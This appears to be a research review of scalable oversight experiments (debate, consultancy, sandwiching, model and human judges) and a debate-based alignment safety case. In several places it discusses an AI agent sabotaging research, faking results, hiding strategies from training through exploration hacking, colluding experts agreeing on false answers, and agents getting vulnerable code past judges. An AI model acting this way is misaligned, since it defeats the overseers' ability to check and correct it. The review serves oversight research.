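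These figures cover only verdicts that turned out to be right, so they don't measure how carefully judges check a critic who is wrong. In the June version of the post, the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues now think the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic for the most part.

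If so, the judge adds little, because a developer could get nearly the same verdicts from an honest critic alone. But a judge who agrees with a good critic for bad reasons would probably agree with a deceptive one too.

In mathematics, models often reached the right final answer through reasoning that made no sense, even on recent olympiad problems they were unlikely to have seen in training. A critic could expose a false step without showing that the answer was wrong. The researchers suggest grading the steps of a solution separately, so that refuting a step would count against the agent.

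### Is this debate or an assisted grader?

Readers of the forum post raised several objections. One, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. Judges accept more solutions in consultancy, and macro-F1 penalises an unbalanced judge even when neither judge has any skill. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random has about 0.40.

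Elasky and colleagues agreed that this could happen and calculated how large the effect was for the larger Qwen pair on code. Random judges with the same acceptance rates would have scored 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. The difference in balance therefore explains about one point of the 14-point lead.

They also reported two simpler measures. One is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected, so random guessing scores 50% whatever the acceptance rate.

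| Problems | Judge | Debate's lead in accuracy | Debate's lead in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 points | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.9 points | 13.1 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 points | 14.3 points |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Maths | gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 points | 5.8 points |

These leads are statistically significant, unlike those in the other three cases. This answers the objection about the measure, though the improvement in plain accuracy is smaller than one would expect from the headline figures. The leads are all over open consultancy, so they don't affect the weaker comparison with the solution alone.

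The same reader also thought the protocol was "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help, rather than real debate. The critic may agree with the agent, and neither of them gains from misleading the judge. The reader argued that research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that their protocol is not adversarial. They let the critic choose its side so that the comparison with open consultancy would be fair, and they plan to train models under both adversarial and non-adversarial rules. In their proposed version, the agent and critic would compete for reward when they disagreed. When they agreed, both would earn nothing if they were right and lose points if they were wrong.

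The objection limits what the experiment can show about debate. The experiment is more relevant to recursive reward modelling, although the critic is an ordinary model that was not trained for reward and has no incentive to deceive.

Another reader pointed out that the agent, the critic and the judge always came from the same family of models. This might make them unusually good at interpreting each other's output, or it might give them the same blind spots. The researchers thought shared blind spots more likely and planned to mix families in later tests.

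### Letting the experts change their minds

If judges have trouble deciding between two experts, the experts could try to settle the matter themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science:

1. Two strong models answer a question independently. The researchers keep only questions on which the models disagree and one of them is right.
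2. Each model explains its answer.
3. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the specific point on which their answers depend.
4. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
5. The last two steps repeat until the models agree or have taken five turns, and a weak judge gives the final answer.

In the debate condition, neither model could change its answer. Here is the average over 12 combinations of questions, experts and judges:

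| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better expert | 64.6% |

The debates gave these judges no useful information about which expert to believe, since the judges did no better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. They still scored much higher than the judge alone, who had to choose from all the options, because the debate narrowed the choice to two, one of which was right.

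Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations. Its average advantage was 21.3 points when the experts were GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but 4.3 points when they were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues think a stronger judge can learn from the conflict between two experts, and that this conflict disappears when the experts reach agreement.

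The method improves the answers of honest experts, but its main weakness for oversight is that the judge does little to check them. The experts agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its overall accuracy was about 63%, so it must have accepted a wrong consensus on more than a third of the questions.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason in good faith. Two dishonest experts could agree on a false answer, because the method lacks the protection of debate's zero-sum rule.

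### People and models judge the same debates

All the judges so far in this section were language models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared language model judges with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair.

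Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements over three rounds, with speeches of up to 100 words. The judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The human experiments involved 507 people. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, similar to the first group but not significantly better than guessing.

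The improvement after debate is encouraging, but the two groups started at different levels. Their final scores differ by nine points, which could easily arise by chance in groups of only about 92 and 80 people (sizes inferred from the percentages). The evidence that debate improved people's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on disputed claims about COVID-19, gives some support to both conclusions. Debate raised human accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views and sceptics both improved by about seven points after debates.

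Model judges moved in different directions after reading Carro and colleagues' debates:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. The debates reduced Gemma's performance to chance.

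Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human judges and doubtful for weaker AI judges. The table also fits a simpler explanation. Most of the models already knew the answers, so a debate could teach them little and could lead them to abandon a correct belief, while the people mostly did not know the answers and had more to gain. A fair comparison would need questions that people and models answer with similar accuracy before the debate.

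The researchers tried to lower the models' starting accuracy by instructing them to hold a true or false general belief. When told to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. With the same kind of instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. But a model that keeps defending a false belief may only be following its instructions, unlike a person who is sincerely mistaken and unconvinced by the evidence.

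### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. As in the experiments with hidden stories, debate looks best when compared with standard consultancy. Its gains over a judge working alone are smaller, and some disappear when the judge can already see the agent's solution.

Recchia and colleagues point out another simple strategy for people who know that a model is usually right, which is to answer a question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise trust the model. A protocol that does no better than this has not helped anyone find the model's mistakes. The strategy would have been useless in Carro and colleagues' study, because the debaters defended both statements equally often.

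That difference comes from whether experimenters assign the sides or let the agents choose. Assigning sides guarantees that one model argues for the wrong answer, but that model may be a poor liar, as in some of the hidden-story experiments. When agents choose, as in Elasky and colleagues' study, a wrong answer is normally an honest mistake, and a critic may be able to find it because nobody is hiding it. Neither arrangement tests a capable agent that has learned to hide its errors.

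A useful test of debate needs a judge weak enough to need help but strong enough to follow the arguments. In a 2024 study, Gemma 7B could not use the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better without them. These limits change with each generation of models and also depend on the task. Compared with consultancy, debate did not improve the gpt-oss judge's accuracy on code, but raised it by about five points on mathematics.

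Finally, judges can test some criticisms but not others. A judge can check a counterexample to a program with a small calculation, without trusting anyone. A reader without other sources can't check a claim about American aviation policy in the 1970s that way. People still improved on such questions, presumably by comparing how plausible and consistent the two accounts were. A skilled liar could learn to fake plausibility and consistency more easily than a calculation.

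Most of these experiments used free-form debate, in which debaters can argue as they like within a length limit, rather than make fixed moves as in prover-estimator debate. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format's limits in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### Can models stand in for human judges?

Using models as judges makes far larger experiments possible. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from models. But the models disagreed so much that the choice of judge could have reversed the conclusion. The study would have found that debate helps if GPT-5.2 had been the only judge, and that debate does serious harm if Gemma had been.

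Models also have their own biases. In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues found that many judges favoured an answer because of its position, more so in debate than under other protocols. Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because they preferred arguments from their own family of models. Experimenters can randomise the order of the answers to counter the position bias, but a preference for a familiar style is harder to remove.

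Adding copies of a model does not reproduce the benefit of adding people. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several people who had read the same debate, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold different beliefs, went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which is not a significant change. Making the copies discuss the question until they agreed lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, which improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Adding copies probably helps little because they make many of the same mistakes.

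These results support using judges from several model families, choosing questions that those judges cannot already answer, and repeating a sample of the trials with people. Judges in hidden-story experiments are less able to answer the questions without help, which may be one reason debate benefited both people and models there.

Developers already use AI judges to give rewards in training, however, and in those systems the model judge is not a substitute for a person, so its own behaviour is what needs measuring. Kenton and colleagues used an AI judge this way in their 2026 training experiment, but the judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out mathematics problems by itself, and the agent trained with debate peaked at 74.7%. The experiment therefore covers an agent only eight percentage points ahead of its judge, a much smaller gap than the one between a layperson and an expert mathematician.

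## When a result from a game counts as evidence

Researchers have little experience of real oversight to compare these experiments with. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company had been documented using a scalable oversight protocol in production as of October 2026. Anyone who wants to rely on such a protocol has to infer its performance from smaller tests.

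### Sandwiching

A game's designers make the judge weak on purpose. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, instead uses gaps in knowledge that people already have. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than most people but worse than experts, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between the two groups:

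1. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from experts.
2. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
3. Experts check the result.
4. If the experts find faults, the researchers revise the method and start again.

For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound health advice from a language model without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. Doctors would then assess the advice.

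Nobody could carry out the third step for a system that outperforms every expert, so the goal is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt. If researchers have revised a method many times in response to experts' corrections, they still need to show that it works on a new task.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified trial at Anthropic. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model, and the researchers scored their answers against existing answer keys instead of bringing in experts. One set of questions came from specialist exams and the other from QuALITY, a collection of questions about short stories, where people had five minutes per question.

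| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people closed somewhat more than half of the gap between their own scores and the experts'. The averages cover only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who had outscored the model without its help.

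People were worse at judging when they were right. When their combined vote reached the highest confidence level, 99%, it was correct on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. The researchers also revealed the right answer after each question, which let people learn which strategies worked. Real overseers could not learn this way.

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to answer exam questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that part of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest, without catching its mistakes. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern. If the first explanation is right, the gain will shrink as models learn what only people used to know.

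*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design, applying it to software development with users who cannot fully specify what they want or check the result.

### Replacing the people with models

Sandwiching experiments are slow because recruiting people and refining the instructions usually take weeks. Artificial sandwiching replaces the non-experts with a weak model, so a trial can finish in hours. Most of the experiments with model judges are of this kind.

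The researcher who proposed this kind of test set conditions for it to be informative. The weak model must be unable to solve the task alone but capable enough to make a real attempt at oversight. The two models must differ in their aims as well as their abilities. If the strong model is more capable and always tries to help, the weak model's best strategy is to ask for the answer and accept it, and we learn nothing about oversight from the experiment. Debate meets this condition by having a debater argue for a wrong answer. A realistic conflict of aims is harder to create for other protocols.

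A reader of the proposal thought that debates over multiple-choice questions also leave out an important part of the problem, which is getting a person's wishes across to the AI system. Researchers could include this part by giving the weak model a private goal and testing whether the strong model serves it.

Replacing people with models also leaves human error unmeasured. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, separate the chance that a check would expose a false claim from the chance that a person carries out the check correctly. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all of its 50 requirements, but it fails one. Checking one requirement at random has a 2% chance of exposing the problem, whatever the model says. If the person overlooks a visible conflict one time in ten, the chance falls to 1.8%. The 2% follows from the task, so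 a calculation or a game can establish it. Only a study of people can measure how often they overlook a conflict, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their simulations, which used only language models, do not estimate this.

### Measuring incentives instead of accuracy

Judge accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with OpenTrust, a protocol in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore produce judge accuracy above 90% with no oversight, and that accuracy would fall sharply if the agent preferred to lie.

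Their alternative is the agent score difference, log(p₁) − log(p₂), which compares how much the judge believes the agent when the agent argues for the right answer (p₁) and for the wrong one (p₂). Under OpenTrust both are 100%, so the difference is zero and the agent gains nothing by being honest.

The demonstration used a version without logarithms, which simplifies to 2 × (p₁ − p₂) and avoids infinite scores when a probability is zero.

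| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| One argument, with no questions from the judge | 1.229 |
| Judge alone | 1.235 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 |

Debate scored highest, but only modestly higher than a judge who ignored the agent. The scores imply that the judge alone gave the right answer an average probability of about 81%, and that the best version of debate raised this to about 86%. The test used a single judge model, GPT-4o-mini. Consultancy scored much lower than a single argument, which suggests that asking the consultant questions made this judge easier to manipulate.

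With this measure, researchers don't have to guess how often an agent will lie, but they still have to assume that a model told to lie does so about as well as a deceptive model would. The measure is also an average, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst score on any single question, because an agent that gets one piece of vulnerable code past its judge may not need to deceive the judge again.

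### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for a hypothetical agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection. After about 12 hours it sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

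The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate, so neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
2. An agent that debates this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

Games could contribute most to the claim about training. Where researchers know the best way to play, they can see whether ordinary training finds it. They can also try out tests for exploration hacking, in which an agent avoids trying a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. A debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide from people. One proposed test stops Alice's training while Bob's continues. If Bob then learns to beat her easily, the two had not yet reached their best play. Researchers could plant exploration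 hacking in a small agent and check that the test detects it, but developers would still have to run the test on the real system. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of reliable guarantees here a major gap.

The claim that good debaters give true answers depends partly on mathematics and partly on human judgement. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, far too long to run, that follows every possible line of argument and asks a simulated human judge about each one. A proof would have to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as this process, despite problems such as obfuscated arguments. It must also be shown that the process would get the answers right, which depends on how well people judge the statements that end such debates.

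Trials with people on real research questions are the best evidence for that. Researchers could check people's verdicts against known answers in mathematics, but good judgement there might not carry over to subjects where nobody can verify the answer. Elasky and colleagues say that their debates over code and logic test only a narrow prerequisite of this safety case, namely whether debate gives a weak judge more accurate verdicts when the answers can be verified.

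No test before release can show that the error rate will stay low, because the agent will meet new situations and may behave differently once it is no longer in training. In the sketch, every answer and action therefore goes to a debate while the agent is in use, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the verdicts. This works only where a few mistakes between rounds of retraining can't do much damage.

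Whether the mistakes are tolerable depends on how the developers use the agent. Buhl and colleagues assume that every mistake is as harmful as possible, then ask how many the agent would need to sabotage the research. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions per run, makes a mistake in 0.1% of them, and needs 50 mistakes in a run for sabotage. It would average ten mistakes per run, which is below that threshold if they are spread evenly across runs. But the average would be the same if the agent made 1,000 mistakes in one run out of a hundred and none in the others. Developers would therefore need to know how mistakes cluster in the real system, which an average error rate from a game would not show.

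Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for justifying systems after they have been developed. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case helps engineers find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Games would suit that purpose well because they can reveal problems early and with few resources, even if they cannot prove that the finished system is safe.

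### Does a failure tell us more than a success?

Games are often easier for the overseer than real work. Somebody knows the right answers, the gap in ability between overseer and model is small, and most models deceive only when told to. This suggests that a failure in a game is more informative than a success, since a protocol that fails under easy conditions is unlikely to work under hard ones.

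For example, suppose a protocol has a 50% chance of working in practice, and that it passes the game 95% of the time if it would work and 70% of the time if it wouldn't. A pass then raises the chance that it works only to 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%.

A sound protocol can fail a game because the players are too weak to use it, which is the best objection to counting a failure as evidence against the protocol. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not beat consultancy in 2023, but debates between more persuasive models did the following year. Suppose that, with weak players, a sound protocol fails the game 40% of the time and an unsound one 55%. If the protocol had a 50% chance of working before the game, a failure lowers that chance only to 42%. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by first checking that the players are capable enough to use the protocol, for example that the judge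 can follow a simple, correct argument.

An experiment can also be easier than reality in one respect and harder in another. Bowman and colleagues made theirs harder by letting people talk to the model but not retrain it or inspect its workings. They argue that a success under this restriction is nearly as good evidence as a success without it. But they also made the experiment easier by showing people the right answers.

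A protocol's failure in a game is most informative when the game is easier for the protocol than real oversight would be, and a success is most informative when the game is harder. A success that depends on an advantage unavailable in reality, such as being able to play a chess position out to the end, shows little about real oversight.

### Can a game isolate a mechanism?

The other general argument for games is that they can show whether a mechanism works. When people answer a scientific question better after a debate, the reason might be the rebuttals, a useful fact, or more time to think. In the pixel game, researchers could search every possible move and compare debate with averaging over random evidence. The comparison showed that most of debate's apparent advantage did not require an opponent. Separating the causes this cleanly would be very hard in a debate about science.

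A mechanism may work in a game only because the designers left out whatever would have made it fail. The Codenames researchers chose their judge's flaws, and a critic could expose some of them with objections that the judge could check in a single comparison. Real judges have flaws that nobody has listed, and they may have no simple way to check an objection. The game shows that criticism can make up for a judge's flaw, but not how often it would do so outside the game.

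A mechanism is more useful outside the game if researchers can identify the conditions it needs and test for them in the new setting. Elasky and colleagues propose that developers audit debate in this way before deploying it, by measuring whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. They base the proposal on only five pairings of models. The audit also requires some questions with known answers, so developers would have to run it on questions similar to the ones they care about.

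It is itself hard to check whether two kinds of question have been correctly judged similar enough. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that there is no clear standard for success in judging what an experiment implies about alignment, and that human judgement on such matters is often systematically wrong. Games have clear scores, so they cannot show how well a protocol handles such judgements.

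More experiments won't necessarily help, because they may share a mistaken assumption. If each of ten studies independently has a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance rises to 20%. Experiments that measure judge accuracy all assume that results on questions with known answers carry over to questions without them.

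Bowkis and colleagues recommend tests that fall between games and real oversight. These could use questions that experts can judge but other people can't, as in sandwiching. They could also use research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the researchers know the results but the model doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues also want tests in which the judge must combine many pieces of related evidence, because they think debate and recursive reward modelling have no good way to do this.
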